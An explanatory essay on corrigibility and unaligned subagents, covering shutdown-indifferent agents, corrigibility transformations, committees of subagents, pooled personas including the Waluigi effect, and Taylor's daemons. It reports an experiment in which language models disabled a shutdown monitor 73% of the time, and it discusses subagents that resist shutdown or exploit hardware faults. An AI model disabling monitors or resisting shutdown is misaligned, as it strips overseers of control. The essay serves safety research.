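The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer making five paperclips before a noon shutdown to making four, but it has no preference between being shut down at noon and being shut down at six. Given some further conditions, it won't give up anything to postpone its shutdown.

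Thornley grants that it is hard to make such an agent always prefer to create helpers that accept shutdown, but gives two reasons not to worry too much. An AI can copy itself perfectly, and a perfect copy will also accept shutdown. To make an equally capable copy that resists shutdown, the agent would probably have to retrain it, and would then face its own problem of getting the copy to do what it wants. People could also watch for such retraining fairly easily, particularly since the agent won't give up anything to hide it in order to run longer.

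This is a good answer when the helper is a copy of the agent, and many helpers could be copies. A general-purpose AI can design stairs if asked, so a specialist may just be a copy with different instructions. But an agent can also use a model that someone else trained, or write a simpler program. A program that makes as much money as possible may well be easier to build than one with the unusual preferences that Thornley recommends.

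Thornley's agent would at least have little reason to disobey an instruction to make only stoppable helpers. If people shut everything down, it expects to be shut down too, and it isn't trying to influence what happens afterwards. However, somebody would have to word the instruction correctly and train the agent to follow it as intended. Thornley's proposal was meant to keep people safe even if such training went wrong.

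*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent that passes its values on, word for word, to every agent it creates. The agent has five values, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step within a fixed number of rounds. The bound holds even if the agent has learned the values slightly wrong. A subagent that designs stairs would presumably need a different fifth value but could keep the other four.

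Somebody might tamper with a copy of an agent, and Nayebi proves that no program can tell, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually finishes running. A program that could always predict this misbehaviour could also predict whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible. But the result only rules out a check that works for every agent and for all time, and Nayebi also shows that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible.

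### Putting the safeguard into the goal

*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a 2024 post subtitled "Subagent Corrigibility Is Not Anti-Natural", argues that the problem of created agents isn't part of corrigibility. The post calls a property anti-natural if a ranking of final outcomes can't straightforwardly capture it, as with willingness to be changed. But creating an unstoppable AI, like steering an asteroid into the Earth, is bad because it does enormous damage that nobody can undo. A ranking can capture that by favouring outcomes that are close to the starting point and easy to reverse. Designers could therefore put this concern into the agent's main goal and work on its willingness to be changed separately.

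If this worked, the safeguard would carry over to helpers for the same reason that the goal does. It would also solve the problem with the stop code. Suppose the builder's main goal takes 5 points off for unstoppable software. That software is now worth 95 and the stoppable software is still worth 99, so the builder writes the stop code even with the correction for indifference. If the stop code lowered the software's value by 6 points, the builder would leave it out, because the loss would be larger than the deduction.

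According to the post, nobody yet has a method for making an agent favour reversible outcomes. A commenter asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in a hundred years whether somebody had manipulated them in 2032. The same difficulty arises with the digger, because stoppable and unstoppable diggers leave identical foundations if nobody ever presses the button. The builder's goal therefore has to be about more than the finished house.

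Soares and colleagues had already considered an explicit penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons, and thought it unsatisfactory. An agent that would benefit from building them has a reason to look for a loophole in the penalty, and Armstrong's trouble defining a subagent suggests that it would find one. *Simplifying Corrigibility* tries to avoid this problem by favouring reversible outcomes in general instead of listing forbidden actions.

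*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) returns to the penalty and proves that it works if we already know which actions to penalize. The basic method lets an agent refuse changes to its goal without giving anything up, so the agent gains nothing by making sacrifices to prevent them. The method then scores each action as though the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. As a result, the agent accepts the changes but otherwise acts as it would have anyway.

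Hudson extends the free refusal to created agents, so an agent loses nothing by making helpers that people can change. Hudson also penalizes creating the wrong kind of agent by more than the difference between the creator's best and worst possible scores. If the builder's options score from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 lowers the score for building the unstoppable software from 100 to −1. Hudson calls the resulting goal recursively corrigible. An agent with this goal accepts changes, and the goal only encourages creating agents whose goals are recursively corrigible too. This also deals with the digger that builds diggers.

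The proof assumes a known list of actions that create the wrong kind of agent. Hudson leaves a full definition for other work and suggests that, for now, the list could include only actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would not cover a builder that used somebody else's trained model. The large penalty also makes uncertain cases difficult. If the penalty applied to risk, a builder that thought some software had a 2% chance of being the wrong kind of agent would count that risk as a loss of about 2 points. That may be healthy caution, or it may be the start of the endless rechecking that Soares and colleagues warned about.

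There is much less evidence about real systems. Hudson gave three language models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When Hudson's prompt gave them the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1%. The drop is large, but it concerns the models' own shutdown, and none of Hudson's experiments tested what kind of agents a model would create. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded work by AI agents and examines whether the agent halts or continues. An agent that halted but left its subagents running would presumably pass. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) excludes from its scope whether shutdown is preserved as a system evolves.

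### What the builder and its owners would say

If we compare the digger only with the builder, it passes the same-goal, loss and intent tests. It shares the builder's goal, its wants cause the builder no loss, and it is trying to help. It might fail the growth test because of the gas pipe, but it would have passed if the plans had been right.

The owners would judge the digger differently, because they wanted a house and also wanted the digging to stop when they pressed the button. They can't stop it even though it shares the goal of a well-meaning main agent, which looked like the safest of the four cases of who is aligned with whom.

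If the word "aligned" is meant to reassure the owners, its definition has to mention them and include what they want the digger to do when they change their minds. Someone who hears that every subagent on the site is aligned might reasonably expect the button to work. They could be wrong if "unaligned" covered only differences in goals, because the digger would then count as aligned but unsafe.

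## When the main agent's goal is built from its parts

The house-builder wanted a house before it had a stair-designer, so we could compare their goals. But some agents have no goal apart from what their parts want. If two friends share a pizza, their goal as a pair is some combination of what each friend wants, so it changes if one friend's taste changes.

This makes the loss test hard to apply, because the subagent's wants are part of the goal we would use to measure the loss. (Christiano's self-driving cars also have no stated overall goal, but their programmers at least wanted them to drive well.) Whether a part can be unaligned with the whole depends on how the parts combine.

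### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent choosing pizza toppings. It prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both together to either one alone, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Its preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pairs of options it prefers neither and keeps what it has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap in either direction if swapping was free.

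A committee of two would behave exactly this way if one member cared only about having pepperoni, the other cared only about having mushrooms, and either could veto a swap. Wentworth points out that a committee like this can represent any agent that chooses among finitely many options and has no circular preferences. (An agent with circular preferences would pay to swap its way back to where it started.) Each member has a score for every option, and the agent prefers B to A exactly when changing from A to B would raise some member's score and lower no member's. The pizza preferences require two members, but other preferences may require more.

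Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Two markets can have the same prices but hold different investments because different traders got rich. The traders will never all agree to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between different distributions of wealth. Wentworth suspects that people are similar. If an AI could work out someone's preferences from a complete brain scan, he expects it would find several optimizers negotiating with each other rather than a single one, though he thinks neither picture is complete.

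In a committee like this, no member disagrees with the committee's preferences, because the committee prefers a change only if no member objects. If the mushroom-lover blocks a swap from mushroom to pepperoni, the committee loses nothing by its own standard, since it had no preference between the two. Under the loss test, a veto is therefore never a sign of an unaligned member, however selfish the member is. Under the same-goal test, both members are unaligned, because each would make a swap that the committee refuses.

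### What the vetoes cost

Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell published a reply, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, had convinced Wentworth that the committee's members could do better by signing a contract, which would turn them into a single agent with complete preferences.

In the reply, John and David have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings as follows.

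| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get three chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So John promises to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy if David allows swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

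Suppose the friends start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. These are the chances of ending up with each pizza and the average value to each friend.

| | No contract | Contract | Randomized contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
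| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Average for John | 3.024 | 3.104 | 3.072 |
| Average for David | 3.024 | 3.056 | 3.072 |

Both friends gain from the simple contract, but John gains more. With other numbers David could lose, for instance if there were many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by randomizing. In the last column, John's promise always holds, but David's holds only with probability 7/9, and the friends randomly determine whether it holds when they sign. Anchovy is then as likely as it was without a contract, and the only change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which both friends prefer to mushroom.

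Wentworth and Lorell argue that an improvement like this is available whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. If there is no such trio, we can describe the agent with a single score for each option. The pizza committee from 2019 has no such trio, because pepperoni and mushroom are the only pair it can't rank. We can give them equal scores and suppose the committee needs a small incentive to swap one for the other. So the reply shows both that Wentworth's example was a poor one and that committees with vetoes often waste opportunities.

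The reply lists several weaknesses in its own argument. The friends think ahead when they sign the contract, but afterwards they consider only whether the next pizza is better than the current one. They also have to agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities that both would accept. And they might simply fail to reach a deal.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who left OpenAI to work on theories of agency, raised a more basic difficulty in a 2025 essay. If two agents settle a conflict by tossing a coin, the loser has a strong incentive to go back on the deal. John has a similar incentive. If he keeps vetoing anchovy while David honours the simple contract, John's average rises to 3.152 and David's falls to 2.960, less than David would get without a contract. Ngo therefore prefers arrangements that each party does best by following, such as letting one person cut a cake and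 the other choose a piece.

The contract also makes it possible for John to be unaligned. Before signing it, he never disagreed with a preference of the pair. Afterwards, he disagrees with one of its ten comparisons, because the pair ranks anchovy above mushroom and he doesn't. If he breaks his promise, the pair gets mushroom more often and anchovy less often, which is worse by its own ranking. By the loss test, he is now an unaligned subagent.

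### Pooling probabilities

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lee, Ngo and a third author combine parts by a kind of averaging instead of by contract. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and define an outcome's value to the agent as the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. For example, a person might have two parts that disagree about how to spend the evening. If the first part were in charge, the person would read on 7% of evenings, run on 3% and have dinner with friends on 90%. By this measure, the first part likes dinner best and running least.

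This treats expecting something and wanting it as the same thing. That seems wrong for a weather forecaster, who may be 90% sure of rain without wanting it. It makes more sense for a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text, because its probabilities also determine what it does. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because training adjusts such a model to maximize the logarithm of the probability it gives to real text.

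If the parts have distributions *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ and weights β₁, …, βₙ that sum to 1, the whole gives outcome *o* the probability

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is logarithmic pooling. It is equivalent to averaging the parts' values for each outcome and turning the averages back into probabilities. It also preserves something of the committee's veto, since an outcome that any part with some weight considers impossible is impossible for the whole. The simpler alternative, linear pooling, averages the probabilities themselves. This is like choosing a part at random each evening and letting it decide.

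To measure whether a part benefits from belonging to the whole, Lee and colleagues define its welfare gap as

E_*P*[log *P*ᵢ] − E_*P*ᵢ[log *P*ᵢ].

Both terms are averages of how much part *i* values what happens. In the first term, the whole chooses what happens, and in the second, part *i* chooses by itself. If the first term is larger, part *i* does better in the whole than on its own.

### When every part gains

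With only two outcomes, two parts that differ can't both gain. More precisely, Lee and colleagues prove that it is impossible for one to gain unless the other loses. If part *i* gives dinner the probability *x*ᵢ and the whole gives it *x*, the part's gap is

(*x* − *x*ᵢ) × log(*x*ᵢ / (1 − *x*ᵢ)).

The logarithm is positive if the part prefers dinner, so that part gains if the whole has dinner more often than the part would. But *x* always lies between *x*₁ and *x*₂, so two parts that prefer dinner can't both gain. Suppose one part would have dinner on 60% of evenings and run on the rest, while the other would have dinner on 90%. At equal weights, the whole has dinner on about 79% of evenings. The first part gains about 0.08 and the second loses about 0.25. If one part preferred running and the other preferred dinner, both would lose.

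With three or more outcomes, every part can gain. Lee and colleagues construct examples for any number of parts and any weights, as long as no part has all the weight. In these examples, the parts share a favourite outcome, and each has its own second choice that the others consider very unlikely. The person who reads, runs and has dinner is a mild example.

| | Read | Run | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
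| First part | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| Second part | 3% | 7% | 90% |
| Whole, at equal weights | 4.6% | 4.6% | 90.8% |

Each part gains about 0.006. For the first part, reading becomes about 2.4 percentage points less likely. Roughly 0.8 of those points go to dinner, which it likes best, for a gain of 0.019. The other 1.6 go to running, for a loss of 0.014.

If the parts disagree more strongly, they both lose.

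| | Read | Run | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| Second part | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Whole, at equal weights | 15.3% | 15.3% | 69.4% |

The whole still has dinner more often than either part would, so the first part gains about 0.05. But the whole also runs three times as often as the first part would, so that part loses about 0.20. Each part has a net loss of about 0.15. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some collections of parts, no fixed positive weights let every part gain, for example when each part is nearly certain of a different outcome.

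With linear pooling, the parts can't all gain, no matter how many outcomes there are. If we average the percentages in the milder example, the person reads on 5% of evenings, runs on 5% and has dinner on 90%. Dinner is no more likely than before, so nothing makes up for the running, and each part loses about 0.017. In general, an average of different distributions is more spread out than they are on average, and parts that value likely outcomes don't benefit from that.

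These gains depend heavily on the choice of the logarithm. In the milder example, each part would gain about 0.28 if the person had dinner with friends every evening, far more than the 0.006 it gains from the pool. Even on its own, a part doesn't get as much value as it could, and it can benefit from joining a whole just because the whole is more predictable. Someone who likes an occasional quiet evening might not see that as a benefit.

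### Who serves whom

The welfare gap shows whether the main agent serves a subagent. Warnings about unaligned subagents are about the reverse, whether the subagent serves the main agent, and one can be true without the other.

We can get closer to the second question by swapping the roles in the formula to calculate how the whole would do, by its own values, if one part took over. In the milder example, the whole would lose about 0.023 if either part took charge, even though both parts are better off in the whole. In the other example, the whole would lose about 0.14. This calculation is essentially the growth test, and it counts every part in both examples as unaligned.

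Yet this comparison keeps the whole's values fixed while one part takes over. If the first part's weight rose to 1, the pooled values would become that part's values, and by those values everything would be going very well. To say that something has gone wrong, we need another standard, such as the whole's values before the change, the other parts' values, or what somebody outside wants. The phrase "unaligned with the main agent" doesn't specify which. John and David avoid this difficulty only because their contract records what they agreed.

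### Splitting an agent at will

We can also divide the parts into smaller parts. A person can be aligned with a group even if the person's desire for sleep isn't. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for welfare, that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses.

For example, we can split the first part of the milder example into two equally weighted parts. One would read on 7.2% of evenings, run on 0.3% and have dinner on 92.5%. The other would read on 5.5%, run on 23.6% and have dinner on 70.9%. They pool to exactly the same distribution as before, so the person behaves no differently. The parent still gains 0.006 from being part of the person. But the part that hates running loses about 0.18, while the other gains about 0.23. We can make that loss as large as we like by making the first of these hate running even more and adjusting the other to compensate.

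Lee and colleagues prove that we can split any agent that gives every outcome some probability into any number of distinct parts, with any weights we choose as long as at least two are positive. We can also choose some of the parts in advance. For example, if we split an agent *P* into two equally weighted parts and choose *Q* as one of them, the other is proportional to *P*²/*Q*.

Suppose an AI assistant gives a harmful answer once in a thousand replies. We can describe it as an equal geometric mixture of two parts, one that gives harmful answers 99% of the time and one that does so about once in a hundred million replies. This split is mathematically valid, but it doesn't show that half of the assistant is dangerous, because we could split any assistant that isn't perfectly harmless in the same way, and we could equally well choose a part that is harmful 5% of the time. So we learn nothing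 from the existence of such a split beyond how often the assistant gives harmful answers.

Requiring every part to gain from the whole would exclude some artificial splits but leave many others. It would exclude the monster, since parts can't all gain when there are only two outcomes. Lee and colleagues also show that, apart from special cases, it excludes splits into parts that are all nearly identical to the whole. But in the milder evening example, we could replace the parts with one that would read on 15% of evenings, run on 1% and have dinner on 84%, and another with reading and running reversed. The person's behaviour would be the same, and each new part would gain about 0.035. The requirement also excludes too much, because the kind of part people worry about, one that the rest of the system constantly suppresses, would probably lose from belonging to it.

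Watching the person in different circumstances would tell us more. Suppose the mix of reading, running and dinner changes from week to week but always matches a pool of the same two parts with different weights. Most possible mixes don't match any such pool, so this would show that a single tension explains the changes. But it wouldn't show how extreme the parts are, since the more extreme pair can produce every mix that the milder pair can. To find that out, we'd need something like a way to switch one part off and see what the other does alone.

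Wentworth's committees have the same problem. Instead of a pepperoni-lover and a mushroom-lover, the two members could both like both toppings but disagree about which is better. This committee would veto the same swaps, so someone who saw only the swaps couldn't tell the two committees apart. Finding an unaligned subagent in one such split therefore shows only that the system can be described that way, unless there is other evidence that it works that way.

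### Benevolent and hostile personas

Lee and colleagues apply their framework to the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. This is the idea that training a language model to have a good trait can make it easier to bring out the opposite trait. They treat a benevolent persona, Luigi, as one part of the model and ask what happens when its weight increases.

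For small changes in the weights, the change in the logarithm of each outcome's probability is approximately

Σ Δβᵢ *v*ᵢ(*o*),

where Δβᵢ is the change in part *i*'s weight and *v*ᵢ(*o*) is how much the part likes outcome *o* compared with what the whole does on average. Each *v*ᵢ therefore acts as a direction in which the part pulls. If Luigi pulls harder but the model's behaviour has to stay almost the same, something must offset the extra pull. Either a part that pulls against Luigi gains weight, or another part on Luigi's side loses some. A cook who adds sugar to a sauce that has to taste almost the same must likewise add something sour or leave out something else sweet.

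Suppose Luigi's pull has size 1 per unit of weight, Waluigi pulls equally hard in the opposite direction, and behaviour can change by at most 0.02 in total. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and no other part on Luigi's side loses weight, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.08. If behaviour could change by 0.10, Waluigi's weight wouldn't have to rise at all.

The weights have to sum to 1, so in this example the other parts must lose 0.18 between them. The simplest version of the paper's theorem assumes that Waluigi is the only part that pulls against Luigi and that no other part loses weight, which leaves nowhere for the extra weight to come from. The result still holds if the weight comes from neutral parts, which pull neither way. But if it comes from a second benevolent persona much like Luigi, the model's behaviour barely changes and Waluigi gains nothing.

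The most important assumption is that behaviour stays almost the same. Lee and colleagues justify it by noting that developers often penalize a model during training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, to preserve its abilities. Yet developers who train a model to be kinder usually want its behaviour to change in that respect. The theorem shows what must happen if they strengthen a benevolent part but allow almost none of its effect, so it doesn't show that making a model kinder always makes it crueller underneath.

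A second theorem supports deliberately bringing out Waluigi, the hostile persona, and then suppressing it. It assumes that training can push a model only in directions its parts already pull. Bringing out Waluigi adds a direction, which may allow a better push away from harmful outcomes. If the old directions allow a push of 3 and the new one adds 4 at right angles to them, the best push has size 5, by Pythagoras's theorem. With the same limit on the change in behaviour, the reduction in the probability of harm is then two thirds larger than it was without the new direction.

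However, the comparison starts from the same behaviour in both cases, so it ignores any harm that bringing out Waluigi does to the model. It also requires Waluigi's direction to be new and relevant to the harm, and it only holds approximately, for small changes. Lee and colleagues call "Luigi" and "Waluigi" heuristic names for components of a probability model, and their results don't require these components to correspond to any mechanism or persona that researchers could find inside a real model. Experiments would have to show whether training produces such personas.

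### Whether minds are made of agents

Kulveit thinks that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, and compares this to strategy before game theory. Generals, gamblers and chess players all knew something about conflict, but few people would have expected one branch of mathematics to cover all of them. Kulveit hopes for a theory in which a whole and its parts are the same type of object, so that the same theory would apply to a department, a company and a country. It would represent goals and beliefs and describe conflicts between levels, such as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal or a whole gains agency at its parts' expense.

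Kulveit considers Garrabrant's Cartesian frames a good attempt, but better suited to actions than to goals. Lee and colleagues' framework satisfies more of the requirements, since its distributions represent goals and a pool of distributions is itself a distribution. The welfare gap also captures a little of what Kulveit calls the "Holy grail", a theory that can express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Kulveit, who would rather have desires that trust the whole, observes that some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their own motives. But the parts in Lee and colleagues' framework don't act on each other, and their weights are given, so it can't describe a part that schemes to get more weight.

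Ngo's essay tries to fill this gap. Ngo argues that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience will develop ways to avoid or win such conflicts. Ngo thinks this happens within people as well as between them, and that similar patterns appear in companies and countries. Ngo also explains why adding up the parts' values isn't enough. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and they form a single agent that maximizes a weighted sum of what they get. Whoever has more weight gets the whole cake, and if their weights are equal, the agent doesn't care how it divides the cake. Such an agent can't value fairness between them, which is probably the first thing they would ask for.

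A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that one theory would fit every scale. The parts of an animal live or die together, so evolution gives them a strong reason to cooperate, whereas the members of a community can succeed at each other's expense. The commenter on Kulveit's dialogue who thought a human mind a poor example of a composite agent also said that seeing it as one is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. That commenter expects the first AI systems with general, human-like abilities to have separate components that aren't much like agents. Kulveit instead expects such a system to be composite in much the way a human mind is.

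The freedom to split agents at will gives the sceptics some support. If we can describe anything as a group of agents, describing something that way is no evidence that its parts are agents. To count as evidence, the description has to predict something that a simpler one doesn't. A mere tendency to run makes running more likely on any given evening. A part that was really an agent might also make running more likely next week, for example by leaving the running shoes by the door, even if the person chose dinner tonight. But a single agent who had decided to run more might leave the shoes there too.

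## Whether an ideal agent would be troubled by unaligned subagents

Part of a person can influence what the person does next week by leaving running shoes by the door, but probably not if the rest of the person sees why the shoes are there. An ideal agent presumably would see why. In February 2017, Jessica Taylor asked in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* whether subagents with their own goals could threaten such an agent, and answered that they probably couldn't. Twelve days later, she took back part of that answer in a post on anti-daemon immune systems.

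### A rocket designed by somebody else

Suppose an agent, A, wants a rocket that will reach Neptune. It could think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilization, B, and ask for a design. Taylor grants that B might supply a rocket that works, because a working rocket is useful for many purposes and B may want one too. But the rocket might also contain robots that B has programmed to pursue B's values once it reaches Neptune.

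A might still expect a better rocket from B than from its own efforts. Taylor compares A to humans with extremely powerful computers, who might find running an unaligned AI the easiest way to solve their mathematical problems.

Taylor was puzzled about why asking B should help at all. B's knowledge of rockets comes from calculations inside the simulation, and A performs every one of them. The results are logical facts, which can be settled by calculation alone, like the thousandth digit of π. If B has worked something out, in a sense A has worked it out too. An ideal agent could learn these facts directly, design its own rocket and ignore B's advice.

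The argument therefore applies even if B is better than A at rockets, has different goals, and would cheat if it could. It requires only that A can learn whatever B computes.

### The toy model

Taylor made the argument precise with a small model. (The notation and the exact scores below are a reconstruction. They fit her description of A as caring more about getting a successful rocket at all than about getting one that isn't treacherous.)

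A rocket design is a string of bits, *x*. Let *S*(*x*) be 1 if the rocket reaches Neptune and 0 if it doesn't, and let *T*(*x*) be 1 if the rocket is treacherous and 0 if it isn't. A's score is 2*S*(*x*) − *T*(*x*), and B's score is *S*(*x*) + *T*(*x*).

| Rocket | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Works, not treacherous | 2 | 1 |
| Works, treacherous | 1 | 2 |
| Fails, not treacherous | 0 | 0 |
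| Fails, treacherous | −1 | 1 |

A observes a string *X*, and B observes another string, *Y*. B then computes a message *m*. A learns *m* by simulating B and chooses a design *r*.

If A can observe *Y* as well, it should choose the *r* that maximizes

E[2*S*(*r*) − *T*(*r*) | *X*, *Y*],

which is its expected score given both strings. The message doesn't appear in the formula. B worked it out from *Y*, and A knows how B works, so the message adds nothing to what A already knows. B can write whatever it likes without changing the rocket.

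A may do worse if it can't observe *Y*. Taylor's example uses a hash function, a procedure for scrambling a string that is easy to carry out but extremely hard to reverse. A rocket works if the hash of its design starts with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the design itself starts with a 1. *X* contains no information. *Y* contains two designs that work, *y*₀ and *y*₁, of which only *y*₁ is treacherous.

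A random design has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of working. If A tried a billion designs a second, it would take about 40 trillion years, on average, to find a rocket that works. But it can check any particular design almost instantly. So B sends *y*₁, and A checks that it works, builds it, and scores 1. If A had known *Y*, it would have built *y*₀ and scored 2.

A can see that *y*₁ starts with a 1, so B hasn't fooled it. A builds a rocket it knows to be treacherous because its only alternative almost certainly fails. A can't repair the design by changing the first bit, because the new string would have a completely different hash.

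Taylor traces the loss to the assumption that B can observe *Y* and A can't. With the scores above, the loss also depends on how the two agents make decisions. Taylor assumes that both use causal decision theory, so each considers only what its own choice will cause. Once A receives *y*₁, its best choice is to build it, and B can rely on this. If A could commit beforehand to refusing any design that starts with a 1, and B knew this, B would do better to send *y*₀, since a loyal rocket is worth 1 to B and no rocket is worth 0. But B might try to commit first.

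The model also doesn't specify how B came to know *Y*. If B had found the two designs by trial and error, A would have had to run the simulation for trillions of years, and could have done the search itself. So B must have had a shortcut or some other source. Taylor finds it "pretty weird" that an idealized agent would lack something its own simulation has.

### Knowing less than one's parts

In some well-known algorithms, the parts do have more knowledge than the whole. Taylor's example is a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It runs a betting market whose traders are programs that trade bets on the statements, and it uses the market prices as its probabilities.

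A trader may work out that a statement is true before the inductor does. The inductor doesn't follow the trader's reasoning, so at first it can take the fact into account only through the trader's bets, which play the same role as B's message. A trader with a goal of its own could bet honestly for a long time, build up wealth, and then spend some of it on moving a price that matters to it.

The inductor does catch up eventually. By definition, no polynomial-time trader can exploit it, where exploiting it means making unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.) *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* sketches a proof that even exponential-time traders can't exploit the inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the *n*th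 day is 2^(2^*n*). These days are so far apart that a polynomial-time trader has time to repeat the slower trader's calculation. But the fifth day in the series is day 4,294,967,296, almost 12 million years after the start.

Taylor suggests that it might be possible to design an algorithm that learns from every logical fact it computes, so that no subagent knows anything the top level doesn't. The main obstacle she sees is that, for an unrelated subject such as rockets, no other method might be as efficient as simulating agents that want something else, and the algorithm might have no way to learn directly from those agents' thoughts. Taylor calls this an "interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis". If the best rocket designers all had to want something other than A's rocket, an agent's goal would limit how good it could be at designing rockets.

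### The cost of reading a subagent's thoughts

A commenter on the post described a sense of "idealized agent" in which A would be right to treat B as an enemy. Suppose an agent with limited time has a method that needs about 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size *n*. It also has an algorithm that it only partly understands, which takes about *n*² steps and gets close to the right answer, but with a small, unknown bias. At a billion steps a second, a problem of size 50 takes 13 days with the agent's own method and 2.5 microseconds with the algorithm. At size 100, the times are 40 trillion years and 10 microseconds. The agent will have to use the algorithm, and since it can't tell which way the bias goes, it may be prudent to assume the worst.

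A reply defended Taylor's premise by arguing that the agent must have some reason to believe that the fast algorithm approximates the slow one, and that whoever knows that reason can probably learn what the algorithm knows. A further comment accepted this but noted that the learning might take a similarly unreasonable amount of time. Another commenter suspected that an inductor could probably extract what its traders know, but not while remaining efficient. This commenter admitted to "gesturing vaguely" at the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

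In the toy model, extraction could take fairly little computation. If B's calculations pass through a trillion strings, A could hash all of them in about 17 minutes and keep any that starts with a 0 and works. A would find *y*₀ if B ever wrote it down. But this is possible only because A has a quick test for what it wants, and B could encode its designs if it expected the search. With a real rocket, A would have to work out from B's thoughts whom the robots would obey, and there may be no quick test for that.

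*Open question*, a later post, asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. It starts from the same intuition, that a daemon contains a smaller calculation that does its useful work. The post calls the smallest circuit an easy version of the problem because choosing that circuit amounts to considering every possible way of extracting the information, which an agent with a deadline can't do.

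The objections show that performing a calculation isn't the same as understanding it, and that understanding may take up most of the time an agent needs. This matters for an agent with limited time, but it doesn't refute Taylor's argument about an agent with unlimited time.

### Whales and cancer

Taylor conceded much of this in her second post. She still thought idealized agents could learn from their subagents in some cases, but probably not in all. She therefore expected even a maximally efficient agent, one that gets as much as possible out of its resources, to have daemons and to use some of those resources to defend itself against them.

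Her rough model is the tree of subagents, in which any handover can corrupt a goal. Suppose the agent has ten subagents, each of these has ten of its own, and each of those has ten more, for a total of 1,110. If one handover in a hundred corrupts a goal, and a corrupted subagent passes its corruption on, about 32 of the 1,110 will have corrupted goals on average. Checking just the ten subagents at the top would prevent about a third of these cases, since a corrupted subagent there corrupts the 110 below it. The rest start lower down, so the agent needs defences there as well.

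Taylor suspected that at least one kind of defence is compatible with maximal efficiency. If daemons take over an agent, they must either defend themselves against daemons of their own or be taken over in turn. Unless the takeovers go on forever, they end with an agent whose defences work. She acknowledged that this wasn't a formal argument.

Her analogy is cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it can't then gather food, and it would need protection against cancers of its own. Any organism that can do what whales do has to devote resources to preventing cancer, so cancer doesn't put whales at a disadvantage compared with organisms that want something different but have to live in the same way.

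This is a claim about competition between values. It gives A some reason to hope that a rival won't beat it merely by having fewer daemons, because an equally capable rival needs defences too. But those defences still take resources, and the claim doesn't help the particular whale that gets cancer. Somebody with only one chance to build a powerful AI is in much the same position as that whale.

The defences may also protect the wrong thing. Taylor imagines an agent that cares only about what happens in an idealized computer but runs on a real one. Real memory chips can be vulnerable to an attack called row hammer, in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits in a neighbouring row change. The agent would guard against errors that can occur in the idealized computer, such as mistakes in estimates made by random sampling. It would have no reason to guard against row hammer,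 because its goal doesn't involve the physical chips, and a subagent could exploit that vulnerability. Taylor notes that the agent might discover the fault anyway, since efficient reasoning about mathematics usually involves some experiment. She also suggests that giving the agent a general preference for having little impact might help, since this could protect the physical world even if nobody had managed to specify that world.

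### Ten per cent at every level

An agent could give up some efficiency for stronger defences, but a larger agent may have to give up more. Taylor imagines a world that spends 10% more on security so that no nation can take it over. Each nation then spends 10% more to protect itself from its cities, each city does the same against individuals, and so on down to the parts of cells. She concludes that total spending on security would rise by far more than 10%.

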